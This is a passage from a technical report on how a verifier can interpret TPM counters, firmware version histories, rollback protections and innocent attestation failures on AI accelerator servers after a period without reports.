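| 5,005 to 5,007 | Unknown | Not at all |
| 5,008 (two reports) | 41 | From storage on Friday |
| 8,192 | 42 | Live at 9 am on Friday, with a fresh nonce |

The numbers fit the account so far, since hourly reports from 4 pm to 11 pm would use the numbers 5,001 to 5,008. But the server could also have signed them all within a minute, so the verifier should check whether their Clock readings are about an hour apart. If they are, and nobody set Clock forward, the server had power for roughly the first eight hours of the silence, and the accelerators could have been working during that time.

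Reports 5,005 to 5,007 are missing. Because resetCount did not change between reports 5,004 and 5,008, a power cut can't have caused the gap. Either the host made the reports and someone lost or withheld them, or software raised the counter three times without completing a report. If the reports form a chain and report 5,007 existed, report 5,008 depends on the hash of 5,007, so the operator can't fabricate a substitute for 5,007 now.

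The verifier can recover some of the missing information by comparing the reports on either side of the gap. If reports 5,004 and 5,008 have the same PCR values, resetCount and restartCount, the host did not load and measure anything unapproved between them, though an accelerator could have restarted on its own.

The duplicate may be harmless. If the two reports numbered 5,008 are identical, one is a copy. If they differ only slightly and their Clock readings are 40 seconds apart, the host probably retried after an error without raising the counter. The verifier should be more concerned if both have a resetCount of 41 but contain measurements that could not come from the same run. That would suggest someone restored an older copy of the TPM's data.

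The jump from 5,008 to 8,192 leaves out 3,183 numbers. resetCount rose by one at the same time, and one unclean stop would raise the counter to 8,192, the next multiple of 4,096. This supports the operator's account of a power failure but doesn't prove it, because a technician could have pulled the plug, or software could have raised the counter to 8,192 one step at a time.

### Separate and integrated TPMs

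All these inferences assume that the TPM's stored data is current. State rollback means restoring an older copy of that data, including its counters. Like a replayed report, the restored data is genuine but out of date. A TPM's exposure to rollback depends partly on where it keeps its data.

A separate TPM stores its counters in permanent memory on its own chip, so no other chip holds a copy that someone could replace. Its weakness is the exposed connection to the processor, which may also let someone with physical access reproduce the machine's PCR values.

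A TPM built into the processor avoids that weakness, but its permanent data is more exposed. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, November 2026), a study of TPMs in personal computers, explains that the integrated TPMs of AMD, Intel and Microsoft have no dedicated on-chip memory for this data. The processor stores it in the same flash chip as the host's firmware.

The processor encrypts the data with keys unique to the device and checks that nobody has altered it. An older copy would also pass this check, because the same processor encrypted it. The processor therefore needs another way to recognise the latest version, and some systems use a further counter inside the flash chip for this.

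This arrangement puts the counter next to the data it protects, but the processor has to access it over an external connection. Avoiding such connections was a main advantage of integrated TPMs. Werling and colleagues argue that the flash chip becomes the weak point for the whole TPM.

For a verifier, the choice involves a trade-off:

| | Separate TPM | Integrated TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Location of stored counters | On the TPM's own chip | Often in flash memory on the motherboard |
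| Evidence with the better physical protection | Counters and Clock | PCR values |
| Evidence with the weaker physical protection | PCR values | Counters and Clock |

An integrated TPM is better for establishing what the host loaded on Friday. A separate TPM seems preferable for counting how often the host has restarted since Tuesday, although a state could attack the TPM chip itself.

### When a TPM may accept older data

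Werling and colleagues found that some systems on sale do not reliably detect when someone has restored an older copy of the TPM's stored data. The systems they name are laptops and desktops, and the study assumes that the attacker has physical access, as the operator of a data centre does. The result does not show that AI servers share the weakness, but a verifier shouldn't assume they are free of it. Buyers often can't find out in advance which flash chip or protection a computer uses.

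On an affected machine, a rollback could remove restarts, powered hours and numbered reports from the record, but it could not add any. The counters would still give valid minimum figures, while their maximum figures would no longer hold. Suppose that since Tuesday the resetCount has risen by one, an ordinary report counter has risen by one and Clock has advanced by ten minutes, and that nobody has set Clock forward:

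| Reading on Friday | If rollback is ruled out | If rollback is possible |
|---|---|---|
| resetCount up by 1 | Exactly one TPM Reset | At least one TPM Reset |
| Report counter up by 1 | Exactly one increment | At least one increment |
| Clock up by 10 minutes, possibly after one unclean stop | Between about 9 and 94 minutes of power | At least about 9 minutes of power |

The weakness therefore matters most when the readings support the operator's account. A resetCount that has risen by three still contradicts a declaration of one restart. But a small advance in Clock could now come from either a long power cut or a machine that ran for most of the silence, so it is no longer good evidence of a power cut. An operator whose power really failed would need other evidence, such as electricity meter records.

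Rollback could also weaken the check for a cleared TPM. If the restored data included the old seed for the owner hierarchy, the enrolled owner key would work again.

Restoring old data doesn't help anyone predict the verifier's next nonce, and the PCR values still describe the latest start-up as well as they did before. The verifier also has its own copies of earlier reports, so it can detect a problem if resetCount was 41 on Tuesday and 39 on Friday. Frequent live reports make it harder to restore old data unnoticed, but when reports stop, the verifier has nothing newer than the last one it received.

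The companies' responses so far give a verifier little to rely on. Werling and colleagues say that none of the organisations they contacted has committed to fixing the underlying faults. By their account, AMD acknowledged the report and sent it for internal review, but has not given a technical assessment. Winbond, which makes flash chips, is considering the problem and may revise its hardware, but has given no timetable. Intel classes the finding about its own products as a security weakness that matters only when combined with the Winbond fault, and the researchers agree.

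Microsoft rated the problem moderate and promised to raise the recommended minimum length of Windows login PINs to six digits. The study focused on PINs because a TPM uses stored counters to limit wrong guesses. Longer PINs take longer to guess, but they don't make resetCount or Clock more reliable.

Werling and colleagues believe that AMD could fix its part of the problem with a firmware update, but that Winbond's part needs new hardware. A firmware update would restore confidence in the counters only if the operator could not reinstall the earlier firmware.

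## Firmware version histories and signs of rollback

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw in its firmware, its signature on the flawed version remains valid. Secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware, so without a further check, an accelerator will still accept the flawed version after the fix is released.

Firmware rollback means replacing firmware with an older version. It is separate from state rollback, which can leave the firmware unchanged.

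An older firmware version matters to a verifier because it may contain a known flaw that lets someone run unapproved code on the chip or falsify its reports. It may also lack a reporting function. For example, if version 8 of an accelerator's firmware added a signed reset count, an accelerator rolled back to version 6 would stop counting resets, even though its signatures and hashes were all genuine.

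A verifier can see an old firmware version in the latest report, but one that ran only between reports is much harder to detect. For example, a server could report version 8 on Tuesday and Friday but run version 6 on Wednesday and Thursday.

### Security versions and one-way fuses

A version number identifies a release. Manufacturers raise it for new features and small repairs as well as security fixes, so a higher number does not mean the previous release was unsafe. They raise the security version number (SVN) only when a fix makes earlier releases unacceptable. The manufacturer's signature covers the SVN, so an operator can't put a higher SVN on an old file.

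A chip can store a minimum SVN in one-way fuses and compare it with the SVN of any firmware it is about to start. The firmware has to pass two tests:

signature is valid, and SVN of the firmware ≥ minimum SVN in the fuses

Suppose version 6 has a serious flaw, version 7 fixes it, and version 8 only adds features:

| Firmware version | SVN | Starts if the minimum is 3 | Starts if the minimum is 4 |
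|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The minimum firmware version can only rise, because nobody can restore a blown fuse. Microchip, a chip manufacturer, describes a counter of 256 fuses that uses one more fuse for each step. The number of fuses limits how many times the minimum can rise. After the last fuse is used, the chip still enforces the highest minimum but can no longer raise it to block later releases.

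Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips, including accelerators. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains the design, distinguishes the SVN of the running firmware from the minimum SVN the chip will accept. In its example, a chip runs firmware with an SVN of 10 while its fuses still allow firmware with SVNs of 7, 8 and 9. This lets an operator return to older firmware if a new release causes trouble. A verifier therefore needs to know the minimum as well, because a high SVN in a report does not show that the chip would refuse older firmware.

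When the root of trust accepts its own firmware with a higher SVN, the minimum for that firmware rises automatically. For some other components, the minimum rises only if a signed list of component versions requires it. In both cases, only code permanently built into the chip can set the fuses, and only in response to signed firmware.

Another fuse can turn the rollback check off. CHIPS Alliance intends it for development and manufacturing, and warns against setting it on chips in ordinary use. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, includes this setting in the chip's measurements, so the verifier can look for it. It also puts both the minimum SVN and the firmware's SVN into a signed certificate.

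### What a fused minimum shows about the past

A minimum security version number (SVN) can rule out an event even when no log covers the period. If Tuesday's signed report gave a minimum SVN of 4, the accelerator should have refused to start firmware version 6, whose SVN is lower, on Wednesday. The verifier still has to trust that the check was on and that nobody defeated it.

If the minimum was 3 on Tuesday and 4 on Friday, the verifier learns less, because version 6 could have run at any time before the increase. The increase still shows that the chip received signed firmware that specified the higher minimum while it was not reporting, which the operator should be able to explain.

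If the minimum was 3 in both reports, the fuses neither prevented nor recorded the use of version 6. Starting older firmware does not require the chip to set another fuse.

### Revoking keys and reference files

Manufacturers can also revoke a signing key. A Caliptra chip holds hashes of several manufacturer keys and has fuses that mark individual keys as revoked. The CHIPS Alliance fuse list provides four such marks for each of two key types and 32 for a third. After a key is revoked, the chip refuses all firmware that relies on it, including releases without flaws. Revocation therefore suits a stolen key better than a single faulty release.

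A manufacturer can instead revoke the certificate that authenticates a file of reference measurements. This changes the verifier's result but does not stop the chip from running the firmware.

| Method | What it prevents | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Nothing | The current version, in the latest report |
| Minimum SVN | Starting firmware with a lower SVN | A permanently higher minimum |
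| Revoked signing key | Starting firmware that relies on that key | A permanent mark in the fuses |
| Revoked reference file | A normal pass when the verifier checks that version | The manufacturer's record of the revocation |

### Matching a report with published measurements

A verifier can use hashes to test whether the version number in a report is correct. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the verifier's software fetches a signed file, called a reference integrity manifest (RIM), that contains the published hashes for the versions listed in the report. The software checks the file's signature and the status of the signing certificate before comparing any hashes.

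NVIDIA also publishes reference measurements for its network adapters and switches, and says that this helps others build their own verifiers. An independent verifier can compare the hashes in a report with the reference measurements for several firmware versions. Software that fetches only the files for the reported versions would record a failure if the hashes belonged to another release, without identifying that release.

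| Reported version | Hashes match | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Version 8 | The chip loaded version 8 when it last started |
| 6 | Version 6 | The chip loaded version 6, and the report says so openly |
| 8 | Version 6 | The version label is wrong, or an update changed only part of the firmware |
| 8 | No published version | The firmware is altered or unpublished, or there is a harmless mismatch |

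To make these comparisons years later, the verifier should keep its own copies of the reference files. According to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, the reference files for these network adapters have been available through the online service since version 40.48.1000, and NVIDIA plans to stop including them in the firmware downloads. A verifier without copies would then depend on the service to keep files for old versions.

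The verifier should also save the result and date of the certificate check. If NVIDIA suspended a certificate between two checks, the same firmware could pass the first and fail the second. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a web page of supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and security mode, includes the status of the reference files and mentions a status called CERTHOLD. This probably refers to a certificate hold, the standard term for a suspension that the issuer can later lift.

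### The rule for HGX Hopper firmware

HGX is NVIDIA's name for the boards that carry a server's GPUs and the switches between them. According to the compatibility matrix, once a system with Hopper-generation HGX boards used for Secure AI has firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA does not support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

"Not supported" could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or that the older firmware might load but NVIDIA does not test the downgrade or help if something goes wrong. The page does not specify which.

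| Reports before and after the silence | If the hardware enforces the rule | If NVIDIA only withholds support |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8.0, then 1.8.0 | 1.7.1 could not have run in between | 1.7.1 may have run in between |
| 1.8.0, then 1.7.1 | The protection failed, or someone changed the hardware | Someone went against NVIDIA's guidance |
| 1.7.1, then 1.8.0 | An ordinary update, though 1.7.1 or older firmware could have run first | The same |

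Until NVIDIA or an independent test establishes whether the hardware enforces the rule, a verifier should use the right-hand column. A laboratory could run that test on a spare board before any silence occurs. Even if the hardware enforces the rule, it wouldn't stop a system with a later release from going back to 1.8.0.

The 1.8.0 in the rule is the version of the HGX firmware as a whole, while a GPU's report gives the version of its VBIOS. To compare them, the verifier needs NVIDIA's release documents to find out which VBIOS came with which HGX release.

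NVIDIA (2025) similarly states in its release notes that it does not support downgrading the ConnectX-8 adapter to a version earlier than 40.45.1020. NVIDIA does not say in that entry whether the adapter would refuse the older file.

### Version 8, then 6, then 8

Sixty-six hours without a report is more than enough time to install version 6 and then reinstall version 8. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* estimates that updating the GPU tray from one earlier release takes about 12 minutes. If a downgrade takes as long, the two changes would take about 24 minutes plus the restarts, and might even fit between two hourly reports.

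The latest report can't show that firmware was rolled back and then restored, because its version and hashes are the same as before the rollback. To detect this, the verifier needs a record that keeps some information from each earlier firmware version.

Most measurements describe only the current firmware and start over when the firmware changes. Caliptra keeps one of these, but it also keeps a cumulative measurement, which CHIPS Alliance calls a journey measurement. Caliptra extends a second register with every firmware version it loads, and does not clear that register when an update takes effect without a restart.

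The toy formula used earlier for measured boot (multiply by 37, add the measurement, keep the last three digits) shows the difference. Let version 8 have the measurement 412 and version 6 the measurement 530:

| Versions loaded since power-on | Current measurement | Cumulative measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 412 | 412 |
| 8, 8 | 412 | 656 |
| 8, 6, 8 | 412 | 050 |

The current measurement is the same in every row. A cumulative value of 050 shows that something else happened, and the operator must supply a log that explains it. If the operator leaves out version 6 and submits a log with version 8 loaded twice, replaying the log gives 656 instead of 050.

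Caliptra applies this method to its own firmware and to other parts of the chip. For each of those parts, it also keeps a counter that goes up when the part restarts or receives new firmware. In the specification's example, a component starts with firmware A, restarts once, changes to B and then restarts twice. The log contains only two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2. From these entries and a final count of 4, the verifier can work out the restarts and calculate the measurement for the sequence A, A, B, B, B.

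In the version 6 example, an honest log would show version 8 at count 0, version 6 at count 1 and version 8 at count 2. If the operator supplied only the first entry, the verifier would calculate the measurement for 8, 8, 8 and find that it did not match.

The verifier should check the root of trust's own firmware history first. CHIPS Alliance warns that a malicious version of this firmware could have altered the stored measurements of other components. It could not have removed its own entry from the separate hardware register that records the root of trust's firmware. If that register shows a known bad version, the verifier should not rely on the other histories from the same run.

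### How a restart removes the history

A Caliptra journey measurement begins at a cold boot. If an accelerator goes from firmware version 8 to 6 and back without losing power, and is then switched off and on, the new cumulative measurement contains one entry, version 8. The component counter also restarts at 0.

This is a serious limitation because the operator attributes the silence to a power failure, which would also have restarted the chip. The verifier therefore can't treat the short history as suspicious. Cumulative measurements are most useful when other evidence, such as an unchanged signed reset count from the accelerator, shows that the chip never restarted.

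A cold restart has the benefit that it should remove any temporary effects of version 6 from the chip. CHIPS Alliance points out that a flaw in one version may affect the next if the device moves between them without clearing its state. But the restart should also remove the record that version 6 ran, so Friday's report may accurately describe the accelerator on Friday while offering no evidence about Wednesday.

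To record firmware changes across power cuts, the chip would need permanent memory and a signature over what it stored there. The options differ in how much they would show:

| Record | Would it reveal version 6 without a later cold restart? | Would it reveal version 6 after one? |
|---|---|---|
| Current version and hashes | No | No |
| Cumulative measurement and its log | Yes | No |
| Signed update counter in ordinary memory | It would show two changes, but not the version | No |
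| Signed update counter in permanent memory | It would show two changes, but not the version | The same |
| Permanent update log that the chip signs | Yes | Yes |
| Update log on the server | Only if the operator kept it intact | The same |

A permanent counter would be simpler than a log. If it rose by two and the operator had declared no updates, the verifier would know that the operator's account was incomplete. The verifier would still need to ask which firmware the operator had installed, since reinstalling version 8 twice could also raise the count by two.

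The host's resetCount can provide some indirect evidence. Because new firmware for the GPU tray of a DGX H100 or H200 needs a chassis power cycle, changing to version 6 and back should raise resetCount by at least two. If it rose by only one, and the verifier can rule out state rollback, the documented update procedure could not have made both changes in that server.

This inference does not cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, which may change without a full restart. It also assumes that the accelerators stayed in the server and that no quicker, undocumented update method exists. A rise of two or more does not by itself show whether firmware changed, because ordinary restarts can cause the same rise.

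### What current accelerators document

The claims NVIDIA documents for its GPUs do not include a minimum SVN, a cumulative measurement, an update log or an update counter, though the chips may have some of these features for internal use. The counters Intel documents for Gaudi record resets, not firmware updates.

Caliptra specifies most of the missing records, although its history does not survive a cold boot. CHIPS Alliance (2025) dates the first release of the specification to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. Accelerators that went on sale before then, such as NVIDIA's H100, came too early to follow the finished specification. For a newer chip, the verifier should ask the manufacturer whether it includes Caliptra and which version it uses. The verifier should also ask whether outside parties can obtain the cumulative measurements, because the manufacturer's software may never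 pass on the history that the root of trust records.

With the evidence documented today, a verifier usually can't rule out the use of version 6 from the GPU's report alone. Its best chance is to combine a minimum firmware version that the hardware is known to enforce with evidence about how often the host restarted.

### The TPM's own firmware

The host's reset counters and Clock depend on the TPM's firmware, which can also change. The December 2025 draft of the Trusted Computing Group's PC profile requires every TPM to provide a way to upgrade its firmware. If the TPM ran older firmware during the silence, the verifier needs to know whether that version had a flaw that affected the counters.

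Every quote includes a firmware version field. Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) explains how a verifier can use this field when it trusts the TPM's endorsement key (EK), the key that the manufacturer normally certifies:

1. The verifier creates a new secret key and encrypts it so that only the TPM with that EK can use it.
2. The host loads the encrypted key into the TPM.
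3. The TPM uses the key to authenticate a statement that contains its firmware version.
4. The verifier checks the statement and records the version alongside the EK.

The new key belongs to the endorsement hierarchy, so the TPM reports its true firmware version. In quotes signed with an owner key, the offset hides the version number, but a change in the number is still visible.

The Trusted Computing Group suggests using this method to check whether a firmware update took effect or whether someone interrupted or bypassed it. In a dispute between states, the resulting statement gives a third party no independent proof, because the verifier also holds the secret key and could have produced the statement itself.

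More fundamentally, the TPM's firmware fills in the version field, so firmware with a serious flaw might be made to report a false version number. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices*, users could previously only assume that a TPM was working correctly.

Version 1.83 of the TPM specification, published in March 2024, defines firmware-limited keys, each of which belongs to one version of the TPM's firmware. If the firmware changes, the TPM gets a different firmware-limited endorsement key, and the small program that starts the firmware certifies it. Old firmware therefore can't identify itself as new merely by changing a number in its report.

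An SVN-limited key is less strict. It stays available as long as the firmware's SVN is at or above a chosen minimum, so a routine update need not replace the key. If a verifier enrols a key that requires an SVN of at least 4, a fresh signature from that key shows that the TPM is running firmware that meets this minimum.

These keys show which firmware made a signature but do not automatically record what ran between two signatures. As with the GPU's signing key, restoring the original firmware may also restore the original key.

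SVN-limited keys are more useful if the host saved quotes during the gap in reporting. Suppose resetCount rose from 41 to 43, and the operator produces a quote from run 42 signed with a key that requires an SVN of 4. The verifier then has evidence that the TPM was running acceptable firmware when it made the quote, although the firmware could have changed later in that run.

Some servers may not have these keys, because the Trusted Computing Group's draft profile does not require TPMs to support either kind. The verifier should check for them when it enrols a machine and, if they are absent, record the ordinary version field in every quote.

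A firmware fix for state rollback, such as the one AMD might issue, would help only if the operator could not undo it. The Trusted Computing Group's guidance does not cover protection against firmware rollback, so the verifier has to ask the TPM's manufacturer how it prevents downgrades.

### When the version is lower after the silence

Suppose the accelerators report version 8 on Tuesday and version 7 on Friday, with valid signatures and hashes that match version 7. If the same chips are present, this is strong evidence that their firmware changed while the server was disconnected, but much weaker evidence of deception. Administrators sometimes have ordinary reasons to return to an earlier release, and an operator trying to hide a rollback would have had good reason to restore version 8 before reconnecting the server.

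How much the rollback matters depends on what changed between the versions. If version 8 only added features and both versions have the same SVN, Friday's report may be as reliable as Tuesday's. If version 7 has a flaw that could let someone falsify measurements, the verifier should not rely on the report until it has other evidence. If version 7 lacks a signed reset count, the report may be accurate but contain less information.

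Before anyone reinstalls version 8, the verifier should ask the operator to leave the server as it is and obtain a fresh report from every accelerator. Reinstalling the firmware could overwrite evidence in the flash memory. The verifier can then ask for the following:

| Evidence to request | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Device identities and individual hashes for all eight accelerators | Whether the whole tray changed, or only one chip that someone replaced |
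| The SVNs of both releases and the minimum in the chip | Whether the chip should have refused version 7 |
| The manufacturer's account of the changes between versions 7 and 8 | Whether version 7 has a relevant flaw or lacks a reporting function |
| The operator's update records and the management controller's log | Who made the change, when and why, according to the operator |
| Signed TPM counters and any quotes saved during the silence | Whether the number of restarts fits that account |

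If the minimum SVN should have blocked version 7, an ordinary downgrade is not a sufficient explanation. The verifier should ask the manufacturer whether the check can be switched off, and arrange an inspection if the chip was supposed to enforce it. A return from HGX Hopper 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 would also justify questioning NVIDIA, but the published rule alone does not show that the hardware protection failed.

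Once the verifier has saved the evidence, the operator can reinstall version 8 under observation. A successful update would restore the newer reporting functions and fixes. If the operator says that version 8 caused the original fault, the update also lets both parties see whether the fault returns.

Even a full explanation for version 7 leaves part of the history unknown, because Friday's report would be the same if the accelerators had gone from version 8 to 6 and then to 7.

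## Suspicious records with innocent causes

A failed measurement, an odd flag or an extra restart can come from a machine that nobody has tampered with. Manufacturers' notices and users' bug reports describe many such cases. The cause often remains uncertain because the people involved mostly wanted a working machine and stopped investigating once they had one.

### A memory repair that changes the measurements

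NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, reach their high-bandwidth memory (HBM3) through many separate channels. If a channel develops a fault, NVIDIA can repair some of these GPUs by permanently switching the channel off, which avoids an unnecessary return. The repair sets fuses in the chip during the diagnostics that come before a return, and the GPU works normally afterwards.

Attestation covers the fuses, so the repair changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers before r550.127.05 don't allow for this, so a verifier checking a repaired GPU with one of those drivers may get a measurement mismatch, as it might if someone had altered the hardware.

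In an advisory explaining these failures, NVIDIA says they are not a security vulnerability and recommends driver r550.127.05 or later, which handles repaired GPUs correctly. The advisory's title gives the affected drivers as r550.0 to r550.90.12, but its list also includes 550.113, so a verifier should use r550.127.05 as the cut-off.

An operator with something to hide could also cite the advisory, because it says only that a failure might come from a repair. Upgrading the driver is a useful test if the verifier saves the failing report first. If the GPU still fails, the memory repair does not explain the mismatch. A pass is less conclusive, because a restart during the upgrade could have removed a temporary alteration. After a pass, the verifier can ask the operator to reinstall the old driver, and a repaired GPU should fail again in the same way because blown fuses are permanent.

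A genuine repair is also evidence of what happened during the silence. If all eight accelerators passed on Tuesday and one has a newly repaired memory channel on Friday, someone ran diagnostics on it in between, which takes power. That is consistent with technicians testing the rack before reconnecting it, but not with a claim that the accelerators were unpowered throughout the silence.

### A failure that only a full stop clears

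Early in 2026, a Google Cloud customer reported that an H100 machine consistently passed GPU attestation after a full stop and start from Google's console, but failed after a reboot with a mismatch in measurement 9. It failed whether the customer had ordered the reboot or Google had carried it out automatically. Further reboots did not help, but another full stop and start did.

Google Cloud now lists the same mismatch as a known issue and recommends the same remedy. It says Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix, but gives no cause. The customer suspected that the failure occurs when a machine restarts without first releasing its hardware. That explanation fits the pattern, but neither company appears to have confirmed it. An outsider can learn little from the number 9, because NVIDIA's reference files give the measurements generic numbered names.

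When a Google machine fails at measurement 9 just after a reboot, Google's notice makes a fault the likely explanation. The later pass adds only limited support for this, because a virtual machine may start on different hardware after a full stop, and the passing report could come from another GPU. Even on the same GPU, a full restart could clear a temporary alteration as well as a fault.

The verifier should compare the GPU's identity before and after the stop. It can also compare the mismatched hash with those from other affected machines. If many unconnected customers get the same wrong value, a shared software fault is more likely than tampering.

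A cloud provider's own records can be out of date. Google Cloud's *Known issues*, a page about its AI machines, warns that after a hardware fault moves a machine to a new host, the machine's metadata may still list the old host. Because the reports now come from different GPUs, the outdated entry could make it look as though someone had swapped the chips. A query to Google's management interface gives the correct host, and the old entry should disappear within 24 hours or after a stop and start.

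### A Safe flag that changed without a reboot

*tpm2_quote and "safe"* (Roberts and Oliver, 2018), a discussion on a mailing list for TPM software, describes a stranger case. Oliver's team had taken quotes from several servers about five minutes apart. The Safe flag, which shows whether Clock might be repeating an earlier value, was 0 in most of the quotes but occasionally changed to 1 and then back to 0. As far as the team could tell, the servers had not restarted, slept or shut down in the meantime. On some Lenovo laptops, the flag was always 1.

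The healthy value of the flag is 1, and 0 should appear only after an unclean stop, though Oliver treated the 1s as the anomaly. So the servers' flags looked abnormal, not the laptops'. A verifier who saw the flag go from 1 to 0 would suspect a sudden loss of power between the two quotes.

Oliver suggested that the processor might be cutting the TPM's power to save energy, causing it to lose its latest Clock value. Roberts, who worked at Intel, thought it sounded like a problem with the TPM. Oliver found that a simulated TPM behaved correctly, which suggested the fault was in the servers' hardware or firmware. He was also talking to the manufacturer of the start-up firmware, but said it seemed to regard TPMs as "esoteric" at best. The exchange ended without a confirmed cause.

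The reset counters in the same quotes could have been used to test the power-saving theory, but Roberts and Oliver did not discuss them. A loss of power should have raised resetCount or restartCount, so if neither changed, the flag itself was probably wrong.

The 1s also appeared only in some kinds of quote, such as those covering PCRs 16 to 18. The Safe flag doesn't depend on which registers a quote covers, so this suggests a software error, either in the TPM or in the program that read the quotes. Oliver had checked the program and the signatures on the quotes. But a valid signature only shows that the TPM produced the data, and the program could still have read the flag from the wrong place.

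### Faults in the verifier's software and files

Sometimes the machine's evidence is sound but the verifier's software can't process it. Red Hat's *measured boot log parsing fails* describes how Keylime, an open-source attestation system, could not attest a virtual machine with secure boot because the event log contained an unexpected vendor_db entry. The error message identified the entry, and the failure happened every time. A verifier could confirm such a fault by starting an identical machine in a laboratory and sending its log to the same software.

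Reference measurements may also be missing. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer reported that NVIDIA's online service had a reference file for a newer version of the H200's VBIOS but not for an older one. Until the manufacturer supplies the missing values, a verifier can't confirm that even unaltered firmware is genuine.

Another user's H100 passed NVIDIA's attestation, but the test program then rejected the result because of a claim about conflicting VBIOS measurements. According to *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, the GPU passed when the user tried a different test program on NVIDIA's advice. This suggests the fault lay in the first program or its acceptance rules.

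A verifier can make that comparison more reliable by running both programs on the same saved evidence. If one accepts a signed report and the other rejects it, the difference must come from the programs, their settings or their reference files. If the verifier tests the GPU a second time instead, the GPU may have changed between the tests. Google Cloud's instructions for its GPU attestation tool explain how to collect the evidence first and check it later.

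Standard advice for customers can make an investigation harder. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* attributes one kind of error to a software flaw or a disruption while the machine was running. It tells the user to reboot the virtual machine, try again, and report the error to NVIDIA if it continues. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to get back to work, but the reboot starts new measurements and could remove whatever caused the failure. After a silence, the verifier should collect all the evidence it can before the operator reboots the virtual machine.

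The guide treats network errors separately. The software retries and, if the problem persists, stops with an error code that gives the reason. A verifier should keep this code because it distinguishes a check that could not be completed from one in which the measurements did not match.

### Wrong versions and rejected updates

NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, a page about DGX B200 servers, describes several firmware problems that could look like tampering or a false maintenance record. In rare cases, the management controller reports the wrong firmware versions for the GPU board while the server is starting. Someone who checked only then might conclude that the operator had installed different firmware. A second query after start-up should return the right versions.

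A firmware update to the ConnectX-7 network adapter can produce a more lasting discrepancy. When the update finishes, the administrator sees a message to reboot. For firmware 28.36.1010 and later, however, a reboot does not load the update properly, and the administrator has to disconnect and restore mains power. Until then, the operator's log may show a completed update while the adapter still runs the old firmware, even if the operator followed the instructions exactly.

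A third problem produces the message "Verification of image … failed" with a severity of "Critical", which could suggest that someone tried to install forged firmware. NVIDIA explains that older and newer VBIOS versions have incompatible data structures, so a direct update from a version before 97.00.5E to one after 97.00.7C may fail. The administrator has to install a version between the two first. A verifier can check this explanation against the version numbers. It doesn't apply if the server already had 97.00.5E or later.

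A legitimate firmware downgrade can also leave an error. Since release 26.07.1 of the DGX B200 firmware bundle, going back to an earlier bundle fails for the retimers, chips that restore weakened signals between components. The retimer firmware is identical in both bundles, so the failure comes from a restriction on reinstalling it, not from a version difference.

When someone removes a fan from one of these servers, the management controller reports a constant speed of 1,848 revolutions per minute rather than a missing fan. NVIDIA attributes this to the way the firmware interprets the voltage of an empty slot, but an investigator might mistake the unchanging figure for fabricated data. The verifier would need someone to look inside the server to check whether the fan is missing.

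### Faults that add restarts

Some GPU faults interrupt work and require a reset. Google Cloud reports two firmware faults in NVIDIA's B200 that can make the GPU's management command stop responding. It tells customers to check for an uptime of more than 65 days or a particular error in the machine's logs. To prevent the problem, it recommends resetting the GPUs at least once every 60 days, which amounts to at least six resets per GPU each year.

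Earlier attestations can help the verifier check this explanation. If they show that the machine restarted twelve days before the silence, the machine did not meet the uptime condition. The operator would then have to rely on the error message, which is in a log the operator may be able to edit.

Other faults need more than one restart. In *Broken GPU due to PCI*, a user was changing an H100's security mode when the system stopped responding. After a reboot, the user still could not read or change the mode, but a cold restart fixed the problem. *Xid 62 / Xid 154 GSP PMU halt crash* describes a Blackwell workstation card whose firmware crashed repeatedly under heavy load. An ordinary reboot did not recover the card, so the user had to cut power to the whole machine each time.

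An operator might describe any of these repairs as "one restart", but the counters could show more:

| Fault or repair | What people did | Likely host resets | Likely accelerator resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 firmware fault | Reset the GPU | 0 | 1 |
| GPU reset that did not complete | Reset the GPU again | 0 | 2 |
| H100 that stopped responding | Rebooted, then restarted from cold | 2 | 1 or 2 |
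| Blackwell card crash | Cut the power, perhaps after trying a reboot | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| ConnectX-7 update | Rebooted as instructed, then cut mains power | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| VBIOS update through an intermediate version | Installed two updates | At least 2, if each needs a power cycle | At least 2 |

A crash loop could raise the restart counts much further. The operator should then be able to supply error messages, repair requests or replacement parts that fit the number of restarts. A repair request that the manufacturer received at the time would be better evidence than a log produced afterwards.

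An accelerator may also fail to return after a reset. NVIDIA warns that HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0 can make a GPU lose its connection to the host during start-up when a security setting called Protected PCIe mode is on. A verifier might receive seven reports where it expected eight and suspect that someone had removed a chip. Earlier reports can show whether the server had the affected firmware, and an inspector can check whether the eighth GPU is still there.

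### How often honest machines raise alarms

Six of these cases involved an anomaly in attestation evidence or a failure to check it. Three have a documented cause: the memory repair, Keylime's parsing error and the missing H200 file. The second test program's results suggested that a software problem caused the H100 rejection. Nobody appears to have confirmed a cause for the failures at measurement 9 or the changing Safe flag. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and people are more likely to publish a fault they want fixed than tampering they want to hide.

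Some expected causes of false alarms are rarely documented in public. Replacing a motherboard that has a separate TPM chip should always remove the enrolled keys, but published accounts of this causing an attestation failure are hard to find. There is slightly more evidence of people installing older versions to avoid a bug. For example, several owners of the Blackwell workstation card tried older drivers to stop crashes, without success.

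No organisation seems to have published a false-alarm rate for a large group of machines under continuous attestation. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting applications, cites a case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues (2025), who found that unexpected operating-system updates caused false positives. *PRA-TLS* doesn't give a rate for these. The remedy is to notify the verifier of updates in advance so that it can add the new hashes to its list.

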